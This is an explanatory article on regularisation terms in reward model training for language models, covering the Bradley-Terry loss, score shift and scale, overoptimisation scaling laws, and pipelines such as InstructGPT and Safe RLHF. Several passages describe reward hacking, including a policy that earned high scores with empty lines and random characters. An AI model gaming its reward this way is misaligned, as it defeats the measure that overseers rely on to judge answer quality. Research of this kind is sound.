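# Regularisation terms in reward model training for language models

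## What the standard reward model loss leaves undetermined

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Developers of language models train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard loss for the reward model, the Bradley-Terry loss, measures only the errors on those comparisons. Many researchers have added a regularisation term, an extra quantity with its own coefficient that penalises some other property of the model, such as the size of its scores or their distance from zero. Their reasons for doing so differ a good deal, and judging them requires knowing what the standard loss already determines,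 which is less than one might expect.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of the task. They then sample two answers from it for each prompt, and labellers mark the one they prefer. Developers train the reward model on these preference pairs. The language model, now called the policy, then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy towards higher scores.

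A reward model is normally a language model with a small linear layer, the head, in place of its usual output layer (Lambert, *Reward Modeling*). The head takes the hidden state h, the vector that the last layer before the head produces at the final token, and turns it into a single score, r = u·h, where u is the vector of the head's weights.

The loss comes from a 1952 statistical model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry for ranking competitors from paired contests. Write r_w for the score of the preferred answer, r_l for the score of the rejected one, and Δ for the gap r_w − r_l. The model's probability that the preferred answer wins is σ(Δ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), so equal scores mean a coin toss. The loss on the pair is

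loss = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^−Δ)

and training lowers its average over all pairs.

The policy is trained to maximise the average score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for this penalty, which are that it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

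The KL penalty that restrains the policy is also called regularisation, but it is applied after the reward model's weights are final, so it cannot change the reward model's scores. A regularisation term in reward model training is part of the reward model's own loss and affects the scores it learns to give. InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) has a KL penalty on its policy, but this is not evidence of a penalty in its reward model.

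### Two gaps in the loss

The standard loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. If a reward model scores them 2 and 1, the loss is 0.313, and it is the same if the scores are 102 and 101. Adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to a prompt therefore leaves the training loss unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat this as a well-known under-specification of the whole family of models, in which two score functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply identical preference probabilities. As a result, the loss doesn't determine what a score of zero means, or whether a 5 on one prompt is better than a 3 on another.

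Training still gives the constant some value. For every pair, the gradients on the preferred and rejected scores are equal and opposite, so the loss doesn't directly push their average up or down. The average depends on the initial weights and on side effects of the updates, since the same weights serve every prompt.

The loss leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt partly because developers usually collect comparisons between answers to the same prompt. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue for comparing answers to different prompts, because these tend to differ more in quality and labellers therefore make fewer mistakes. Enough of these comparisons would also link the prompts' constants, leaving only one free constant for the whole model.

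The loss can also leave the size of the scores undetermined. Scores of 20 and 10 put two answers in the same order as scores of 2 and 1, but they reduce the loss from 0.313 to about 0.00005. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap Δ between the scores is −1/(1 + e^Δ), which is about −0.27 at a gap of 1 and about −0.00005 at a gap of 10. Because the slope never reaches zero, a model that already ranks every training pair correctly can lower its loss further by multiplying all its scores by any number greater than one, so no finite set of scores minimises the loss. Statisticians call data separable if some setting of the model can rank every pair correctly.

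Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that when gradient descent trains a linear head, the loss tends to zero and the head converges in direction to the max-margin separator, the shortest vector u for which u·(h_w − h_l) is at least 1 on every training pair. Their theorem assumes that the hidden states stay fixed and only the head learns, that the training answers are one token long, that some head ranks every pair correctly, and that the learning rate is small enough. It follows that the head's length grows without bound, because no finite gap has zero loss, so the loss can tend to zero only if every gap grows without bound.

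The gap grows slowly, though. Once the gap Δ on a pair is large, the slope of the loss is roughly e^−Δ in magnitude, so the gap grows about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. Lambert describes a single pass over the data as the most common practice, used to avoid overfitting, and the scores may still be quite moderate after one pass. The gap diverges only in the limit of continued training, and how large it gets in a real run has to be measured.

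Real preference data is usually separable by a network with enough capacity, because most pairs have only one label. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers give N/2 pairs with one label each. The observed fraction of labellers who prefer the first answer is then always 0 or 1, and the network can rank every training pair as labelled, even where the label is wrong. Wrong labels may be common, since about 67.5% of labels are correct in an illustrative calculation by Sun and colleagues that assumes Gaussian scores and labellers of moderate sensitivity. The data would not be separable if many labellers judged the same pair and disagreed. If a fraction p of them preferred the first answer, the loss on that pair would be lowest at a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.1 for p = 0.75, and would rise if the gap were larger.

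Sun and colleagues also prove that with enough comparisons, and some regularity assumptions, the estimated score differences converge to the true ones, which would eventually settle the scale. Score differences are harder to estimate for lopsided pairs, where one answer is strongly preferred. A small error in the predicted probability p is divided by p(1 − p) to get the error in the score gap, so the same error in p produces a score-gap error about 25 times larger at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. They advise comparing answers that are fairly close in quality.

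### Shift, scale and order

The two gaps suggest a test for any penalty: does it shift the scores, rescale them, or change which answer ranks higher? The consequences for the policy are very different, and for the KL-penalised objective one can work them out exactly. Rafailov and colleagues give the best possible policy in closed form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, x the prompt and y the answer. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one.

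Adding a constant c(x) to every score for a prompt x does not change the optimal policy, because it multiplies each numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), which cancels. Multiplying every score by k has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient β by k, because the exponent becomes k·r/β in both cases.

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, their scores are 2 and 1, and β is 1. The optimal policy then picks the first answer 73% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change this. Multiplying the original scores by 10 raises it to 99.995%, and also raising β to 10 brings it back to 73%.

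Pairwise accuracy, the usual benchmark for reward models, is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher score. Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without training a policy, by sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Both depend only on how answers to the same prompt are ranked, so shifting the scores or rescaling them by a positive factor changes neither the accuracy nor the answer selected.

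| Change to the scores (2, 1) | Pairwise accuracy and best-of-n | Optimal policy under the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, to (102, 101) | No effect | No effect |
| Scale, to (20, 10) | No effect | Same as a KL coefficient ten times smaller |
| Order, to (1, 2) | Different winner | Different at every KL coefficient |

If a penalty raises benchmark accuracy, it must have changed the order of some answers. If a penalty shrinks the scores, and experimenters use the same β to train policies with the penalised and unpenalised reward models, the comparison mixes the effect of the penalty with that of a stronger KL penalty. Separating the two effects requires a sweep over β for each reward model.

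Some changes to the scores fit no single row of the table. Passing scores through a sigmoid keeps their order but shrinks the gaps between the best answers more than those in the middle. Best-of-n therefore stays the same, but the KL-penalised policy changes, and no single β can undo the change. Scaling scores by a different factor for each prompt has a similar effect. Sun and colleagues argue that, for sampling-based optimisation and similar settings, a reward model needs to be right only up to a monotonic transformation. This does not hold for a KL-penalised policy. Razin and colleagues divide score gaps by the standard deviation of the scores because differences in scale are arbitrary. They cite earlier work in which larger normalised gaps helped reinforcement learning.

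The closed form also describes an ideal endpoint, and a finite PPO run may respond to a shift differently. A penalty's formula is not enough to determine the result of the test either. With a linear head, for example, a penalty on the size of the scores limits their scale but also stops the head's slow drift towards the max-margin direction, and a head that points in a different direction can rank unseen answers differently.

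### Overoptimisation

The most ambitious claims for reward model penalties concern overoptimisation, the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Detecting it requires measuring true quality repeatedly during optimisation, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its scores as true quality. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

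It rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants that they fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The second peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls much more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable because its slope is infinite at the origin, where they say it probably fails.

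The gold score declined less with larger reward models. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every size and b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the b term to out-of-distribution failures, in which the policy drifts to answers unlike the training data and the proxy and gold scores diverge. Independent noise in the proxy would not produce the decline, because in their simple Gaussian model such noise only makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score.

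More data helped too, though the pattern was less clean. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. In a test near that threshold, making four passes over the same data did not change the gold score, but using four times as much fresh data improved it substantially. Policy size mattered little, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

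Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting policy, a run with the penalty reached a higher proxy score than a run without it, but its gold score was not measurably higher. The penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance, which they compare to early stopping. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other runs.

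Their finding has an implication for reward model penalties that they do not mention. Shrinking all the scores by a common factor is equivalent, at the optimum, to using a larger KL coefficient. If the KL coefficient only determines where on the curve a run stops, then a penalty that only shrinks the scores should also change only the stopping point. For best-of-n, we can tell without the experiment that shrinking the scores leaves the curve unchanged, because the whole curve depends on the ranking, which shrinking preserves. Gao and colleagues recentred and rescaled their reward models after the runs, and note that this does not affect best-of-n.

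*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* does not test any penalty in the reward model's own loss. It varies the sizes of the reward model, its training data and the policy, as well as the optimisation method and the KL coefficient, and leaves to future work ways of making reward models more robust. The paper is therefore evidence that overoptimisation occurs, but not that such a penalty reduces it.

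The meaning of "over-optimization" has also shifted. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues for the term but uses it to describe preference probabilities that converge to 1, which is the divergence on separable data. It presents a KL term in the reward model's own objective, which moderates the growth of the score gap, as a theoretical guarantee against this. Gao and colleagues measured a fall in gold score under optimisation, and preventing the divergence can leave that fall unchanged.

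The same rise and fall also appears in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, when GPT-4's verdicts stand in for the gold score. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for the general shape.

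The most recent large test is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, who went after the part that Gao and colleagues had left untidy, the role of data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons M runs from 600 to 300,000. In their theory the true rewards of answers are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation s, and no policy with a KL budget of K can gain more than

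s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over the starting policy, where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first part of the minimum reproduces the early rise with the square root of the KL divergence. The second is a ceiling that the data impose, and it lifts very slowly: with p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 24%.

The measured peaks fit a straight line in √(log M) well. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, R² is 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a line in M. A line in log M gives 0.990, which is statistically indistinguishable for that proxy, but √(log M) fits the larger proxies better when the labels are noiseless. With noisy labels, about a third of which differ from the gold model's ranking, R² falls to between 0.947 and 0.963. Aouad and colleagues optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting a fixed pool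 of 8,192 answers per prompt rather than training a policy, and they used no human labels.

Their proof contains a hint about what a useful penalty would have to do. It uses a proxy that gives each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons, which is the average for an answer that appears in no comparison. With such a proxy, the expected gold score equals the expected proxy score for every policy, so overoptimisation cannot occur on average. Turning ordinary scores into this proxy means pulling poorly supported answers towards the average more strongly than well-supported ones, which changes the order of the answers. Aouad and colleagues did not try to train reward models towards this ideal. They minimised the plain pairwise loss in one pass over the data, with a small weight decay of 0.001 and no penalty on the scores.

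## How InstructGPT and other pipelines limited overfitting

In 2026, Aouad and colleagues used a plain pairwise loss and a single pass over the data, an approach that dates from OpenAI's first experiments with language models in 2019. InstructGPT, the best-known pipeline of this kind, has no penalty in its reward model's loss. Its developers prevented overfitting mainly by controlling how often the reward model trained on the same answers. A 2017 project penalised the reward model's weights, but it trained small networks from scratch on at most a few thousand comparisons.

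Researchers use the word "regularisation" for all of the following techniques, so it is easy to credit a pipeline with a penalty that it never had:

- Weight decay and dropout act on the inside of the network. An L2 penalty adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a coefficient. Weight decay has a similar effect, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero during training, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them.
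- Limits on data reuse leave the loss alone. They restrict how many times the network trains on the same text, for example by stopping after one epoch, which is one full pass over the data.
- An added loss term on the outputs penalises a property of what the network computes, such as the square of each score.

An L2 penalty is also a regularisation term in the sense that it is part of the loss. But it depends only on the weights, so two networks that give identical scores can have different penalties.

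### Weight penalties in 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, without using a language model. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better clip. The reward model learned from these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, where a clip's score was the sum of its predicted rewards. The researchers trained the reward model alongside the policy and collected new comparisons throughout.

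Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model many times over on few comparisons, 700 for a typical robotics task and 5,500 for an Atari game. On Atari, the model trained for 200 epochs before policy training began, then looped continuously over the latest 3,000 labels. Such repetition can lead a network to memorise its data. They therefore held out a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, and adjusted the coefficient of an L2 penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also used dropout in the Atari networks, at a rate of 0.5.

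The lower limit of 1.1 means that they aimed for mild overfitting rather than none. A penalty strong enough to bring the ratio down to 1 would probably have stopped the network from learning much. An L2 penalty also sets the scale of the scores, which the plain loss leaves undetermined on separable data. With a linear head, doubling the head's weights doubles every gap but quadruples the penalty. The loss can only fall towards zero, so beyond some point widening the gaps adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss.

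Their other precaution was to assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability that the first clip wins becomes

P = 0.9·σ(Δ) + 0.05

and never leaves the range from 0.05 to 0.95. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better than the other. This makes wrong labels much less harmful. If the label contradicts a gap of 10, the plain loss is 10 and its slope is about 1, so the pair pulls hard on the weights. Under the 10% assumption the loss is 3.0 and the slope about 0.0008. The assumption doesn't stop the scores from growing, though. On a correctly ranked pair the loss still falls as the gap widens, towards a floor of 0.051.

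Christiano and colleagues write that early experiments found their modifications helpful, and they ran an ablation that removed the L2 penalty but kept dropout. However, they draw no conclusion about the penalty when they discuss the ablations, and focus on other results, such as the bizarre behaviour that followed when they collected all the comparisons at the start. The ablations also used synthetic labels computed from the true reward. These labels contain no human errors, and memorising human errors is one of the main things a weight penalty might prevent.

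They also normalised the rewards to mean zero and a fixed standard deviation before training the policy, because comparisons do not determine the reward's zero point. The standard deviation was 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. They note that changing the policy's learning rate and exploration bonus would have had the same effect as the Atari setting.

### One epoch and normalised scores

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Labellers chose the best of four texts, and the loss was the negative log of the probability the reward model gave their choice. With two texts, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers trained the reward model for a single epoch to avoid overfitting to the small amount of human data. They also turned dropout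 off and mention no L2 penalty.

Pretraining is probably why one pass over 5,000 comparisons could be enough for a simple task such as writing in a positive tone. The reward model started from a language model that already represented text well, whereas the networks of 2017 had to learn what a game screen looks like from the comparisons themselves.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried, without success, to use one shared network for the reward model and the policy. They had at most 60,000 labelled samples for the reward model, but 2 million training episodes for the policy. Keeping the shared network good at scoring would have required many epochs over the labelled samples, which would have caused overfitting.

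"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" normalised the reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over texts sampled from the starting model, to keep their scale consistent across training. In some runs, it retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, each time with a new randomly initialised output layer. Without normalisation, each retraining could have changed the scale of the scores and therefore the effective strength of the KL penalty.

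Normalisation also set the zero point of the scores, which mattered in this pipeline because the researchers fixed some scores by hand. They do not discuss this use. If a text had no full stop or line break in the right place, they replaced its score with −1, which on the normalised scale is one standard deviation below the average for texts from the starting model. If that average had been −5 instead of 0, the same rule would have rewarded badly formatted texts.

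*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the plain pairwise loss on about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They too trained for one epoch. Afterwards they shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and they mention no rescaling. Because the order of the data and the initial weights of the head affected the result, they trained each reward model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. Selecting on validation data favours models that generalise and leaves the loss unchanged.

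*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives another reason, a statistical one, for centring the scores in methods such as PPO. Adding a constant to all the scores can make the policy's gradients noisier. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability, and the answers score 2 and 1. The simplest gradient estimate for the log-odds of the first answer is 1 if the policy samples that answer and −0.5 if it samples the other, with an average of 0.25. After adding 100 to both scores, the estimates are 51 and −50.5. The average is still 0.25, but a single sample is now almost useless for estimating it. PPO reduces this noise by subtracting a learned estimate of the expected score, so a large offset adds the most noise while that estimate is poor.

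Rafailov and colleagues say earlier work normalised the average score to zero for every prompt. The OpenAI papers describe a weaker normalisation, which sets only the average over a whole set of prompts to zero. One constant can't remove the separate offset that the plain loss allows for each prompt. After this normalisation, an average answer to one prompt may still score 3 and an average answer to another −3.

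### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, the family of instruction-following models that OpenAI made from GPT-3. The reward model has 6 billion parameters and learned from rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. To collect comparisons faster, the researchers asked labellers to rank between 4 and 9 answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36.

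Ouyang and colleagues at first shuffled the comparisons from all prompts into one dataset, and found that a single pass over it made the reward model overfit. With K = 9, each of a prompt's nine answers is compared with the other eight, giving 36 comparisons. Shuffling scatters these across the dataset, so the network can update its weights on the same answer up to eight separate times within one epoch. They explain in a footnote that the model tends to overfit after one epoch, so repeating data within an epoch has the same effect.

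The comparisons also provide less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, the comparison of A with C adds nothing. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways without ties, while the 36 comparisons between them would have about 69 billion possible outcomes if they were independent.

Their solution was to treat all the comparisons from one prompt as a single element of a batch. The network computes nine scores, and the loss for the prompt is the average over all 36 comparisons:

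loss = −(1/36) · Σ log σ(r_w − r_l)

Each answer now contributes to just one weight update per epoch. Suppose all nine scores are equal at the start. Each comparison then pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with a force of 1/2, before averaging over the 36 comparisons. The top answer wins all eight of its comparisons, so its score gets a total upward push of 8 × 1/2 ÷ 36, or about 0.11. The fifth answer wins four and loses four, so its pushes cancel. The bottom answer gets a downward push of about 0.11. Processing the comparisons together also saves computation, since the network needs nine forward passes, one per answer, whereas Ouyang and colleagues count 36 for separate comparisons.

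Ouyang and colleagues report that the reward model no longer overfitted and that its validation accuracy and loss were much better, but they give no figures. Grouping each prompt's comparisons also changed more than the amount of repetition. In the shuffled dataset, a prompt with nine answers counts six times as much as a prompt with four, while averaging gives them equal weight. Grouping probably also reduced the number of weight updates. With 64 prompts per batch, 33,000 prompts take about 520 updates. Batches of 64 separate comparisons would have taken at least 3,000, even if every prompt had only four answers. Ouyang and colleagues' explanation that repetition caused the overfitting is plausible, but they describe no experiment that separates these effects.

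InstructGPT's appendix describes training the reward model for one epoch, on batches of 64 prompts with up to 2,304 comparisons, with a learning rate that fell from 9 × 10⁻⁶ to a tenth of that by the end. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but with several epochs the model quickly overfitted and the validation loss clearly deteriorated.

Before training the policy, Ouyang et al. added a bias to InstructGPT's reward model so that demonstrations written by labellers had an average score of 0. They explain that the loss does not change when all rewards shift by the same amount. The bias is applied after the reward model has been trained, so it does not regularise the weights.

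The reward loss that Ouyang and colleagues give for InstructGPT has no explicit penalty, only the log-sigmoid term averaged over comparisons. Their account of reward model training does not mention weight decay or dropout either. They may have left out an optimiser setting, but a penalty on the scores would have belonged in the formula. Grouping the comparisons also adds no constraint on the shift or scale of the scores.

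InstructGPT uses regularisation in stages other than reward model training, which may explain why people associate it with penalties. Supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3 on the demonstrations used dropout at a rate of 0.2, and the KL penalty on the policy had a coefficient of 0.02.

| Pipeline | Passes over the comparisons | L2 penalty or dropout in the reward model | Penalty on the scores | Normalisation |
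|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Many | L2 penalty, and dropout in some tasks | None | Mean 0, fixed standard deviation |
| Ziegler and colleagues | One per training run | Dropout off, no L2 penalty stated | None | Mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's texts |
| Stiennon and colleagues | One | None stated | None | Mean 0 on reference summaries |
| Ouyang and colleagues | One, with each prompt's comparisons together | None stated | None | Mean 0 on demonstrations |

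Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether their reward models had overfitted to the labellers. They split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group and 72.4% on the training groups. This loss of about three points is small, considering that the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The test provides little evidence about overoptimisation because it varies the labellers but not the kind of answers they judge.

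### What a second epoch does

The harm from extra epochs depends on whether one measures loss or accuracy. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly and every gap has the same size g. Its validation loss is

0.7·log(1 + e^−g) + 0.3·log(1 + e^g)

The validation loss is lowest when the score gap g is 0.85, where it is 0.61. At g = 3 the loss is 0.95, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every answer the same score. Accuracy is 70% at both gaps. Further training on separable data widens the gaps, so the validation loss can get much worse while the ranking of unseen answers stays the same.

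This may be why reports about extra epochs disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that validation loss deteriorated after several epochs, while *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of answer length in RLHF, measured accuracy. The study trained until accuracy on held-out data stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. In a separate analysis it continued to five epochs, and even then accuracy did not fall significantly. In InstructGPT, however, grouping comparisons instead of shuffling them improved accuracy as well as loss, so the repetition caused by shuffling had apparently damaged the ranking too.

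The number of epochs a reward model can train for without overfitting also depends on how much of the network is trainable. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) used two epochs with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. On a training set of up to 400,000 examples, the validation loss levelled off during the second epoch, and a third brought no improvement. The paper used only one epoch when training all the weights, which it describes as more prone to overfitting.

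Early stopping does not make a reward model safe to optimise against. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) trained smaller reward models on labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model. With the standard loss, the smaller models began to overfit after one or two epochs. A policy trained against the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss still began to overoptimise within a few thousand steps. The paper's own method, which revises the labels during training, avoided this over a run of the same length.

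*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) limited reward model training to one epoch at a low learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ because the model overfitted easily. In early PPO runs, the policy soon learned to get high scores by producing empty lines, random characters and unfinished words. The paper then normalised the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to stabilise training. The final model showed no improvement in performance.

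### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

A single pass over the training data still seems to be the norm, as Lambert describes it. The experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used reward models trained for one epoch, with settings from a 2024 recipe that includes the AdamW optimiser and weight decay. The paper's gradient regularisation applies to the policy's training. For one task, the smaller reward models were not accurate enough with 43,008 preference pairs, so the researchers doubled the number. Aouad and colleagues use much the same recipe.

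Weight decay in such a recipe is much weaker than the tuned L2 penalty of 2017. At each step, AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, this shrinks the weights by a total of 0.05% over 5,000 steps if the coefficient is 0.01, and by 0.005% if it is 0.001, the value Aouad and colleagues used. Such a small change can hardly restrain the size of the scores, so for most purposes a reward model trained for one epoch with weight decay is equivalent to one trained on the loss alone. The limit on epochs is likely to matter far more than weight decay.

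Two research recipes can't establish what most developers do, and there are exceptions, such as Meta's Llama 2, which added a margin to the pairwise loss. Many teams also no longer train their own reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, took its scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a publicly available reward model. The reward model's original developers had already chosen any regularisation used in its training. Answers had grown longer in earlier stages of *Rufus-Air*'s training without becoming correspondingly more useful, so the recipe subtracted a penalty proportional to length from the reward. It also tracked the reward model's score on separate prompts every five steps, and the released policy came from iteration 29.

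## Penalties on the size of the scores

Since 2023, several teams have added a penalty on the scores themselves to the reward model's loss, aiming for steadier training, better generalisation, or scores on a predictable scale. The effect of such a penalty on a single pair is easy to calculate. It is much less clear whether the penalty helps a trained model, because the published experiments hardly test this.

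### The squared score in Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained two models on separate judgements of the same answers, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The policy then had to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. They added the mean squared score to both losses. For the reward model this gives

loss = average over pairs of −log σ(r_w − r_l) + μ · average over answers of r²

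They say they added these terms "to get better generalizability and stabilize the training process", and offer no further argument.

Take a single pair, and write m for the average of its two scores and Δ for the gap. The mean of r_w² and r_l² is then m² + Δ²/4, so the penalty has one part for the shift and another for the scale. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on m at all. Any positive μ, however small, therefore makes m = 0 the best choice and removes the freedom to add a constant to both scores. (Some of the penalties that centre the scores keep only this first part.)

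The gap is different, because here the loss and the penalty pull in opposite directions. Their sum, log(1 + e^−Δ) + μΔ²/4, is lowest where

σ(−Δ) = μΔ/2

The left side falls as Δ grows and the right side rises, so the equation has exactly one solution. At μ = 0.01, Δ is about 3.9, with scores of roughly +1.96 and −1.96.

| μ | Best gap for one pair | Probability that the preferred answer wins |
|---|---|---|
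| 0 | No finite optimum | Approaches 1 |
| 0.001 | 5.8 | 0.997 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The best gap changes slowly with μ. At μ = 0.01, the penalty has very little effect until the gap is large. At a gap of 1, the penalty's slope is 0.005, about 2% of the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss, and at a gap of 3 it is about a third of that loss's slope. A reward model that stops training with gaps of 1 or 2 would have had much the same gaps without the penalty.

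The penalty has little effect on disputed pairs. If three quarters of the labellers prefer the first answer, the best gap without a penalty is 1.10, and μ = 0.01 lowers it to 1.07. The same penalty reduces an infinite gap to 3.9, so it does not simply rescale all gaps by the same factor.

Setting μ = 0.01 is probably too weak to improve validation loss by itself. The reward models in *Safe RLHF* ranked about 77% of test pairs correctly. If the gap were the same size for every test pair, the test loss would be lowest at a gap of 1.2, far below the best training gap of 3.9. Bringing the best training gap down to 1.2 would take a μ of about 0.4, forty times the value used in *Safe RLHF*. The problem is usually less severe than this in a real network, because gaps tend to be smaller on unseen pairs than on training pairs. The scores of each pair also can't be set independently, because all pairs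 share the network's weights. The penalty could therefore still change how the network ranks new answers, but the formula gives no reason to expect an improvement.

Dai and colleagues ran their pipeline three times, with μ = 0 in the first round and μ = 0.01 in the other two, which is close to a natural experiment on the effect of μ. The reward model's test accuracy was 78.1% in the first round, then 75.7% and 77.3%. The cost model ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly in the first round, then 76.1% and 74.2%.

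These figures can't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the data also changed between rounds. Each round used answers from the latest policy, and from the second round on the researchers wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, which may well have made the test pairs harder. The figures show that the pipeline could run without the penalty. After the first round, the policy's answers had already moved clearly towards lower cost.

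None of the ablations in *Safe RLHF* removes the squared-score term. They compare separate labels for helpfulness and harm against a single label, an adaptive weight on the cost against seven fixed weights, and the cost model against a plain safety classifier.

In the cost model, the penalty has a side effect that the authors don't discuss. Labellers also marked each answer as harmful or harmless, and extra loss terms push the cost of harmful answers above zero and that of harmless answers below it. The penalty pulls all costs back towards zero. If only the safety label and the penalty counted, the loss on a harmless answer would be lowest at a cost of about −3.4 when μ = 0.01. The limit on the policy's average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the two rounds that used the penalty. How strict a limit of −3 is depends on the scale of the costs. If a stronger penalty halved every cost,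 a policy's average cost could go from −4 to −2 and break the limit even though its answers were the same. One would have to change the limit to correct this, because changing the KL coefficient would not be enough.

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that take images as well as text, but it adds little evidence about the penalty. Its main text gives both losses without the squared-score term, and the only change is a weight on the safety-label terms of the cost model. Ji and colleagues may still have trained with the penalty, since Dai and colleagues also left it out of their main text and put it in an appendix. In one experiment, increasing the preference data from 5,000 to 30,000 pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 82.2% to 86.3%. Another compared fixed and adaptive weights on the cost. Neither experiment was about the size of the scores.

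### Volatile scores in ChatGLM-RLHF

Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, describe a more specific problem. They were training reward models for ChatGLM, a Chinese chat service, on 221,866 comparisons, and saw that the distribution of scores was highly volatile during training. They took this as a sign of instability and added

r_w² + r_l²

to the loss. In their reading, the term places a Gaussian prior with mean zero on the scores and so restrains their volatility.

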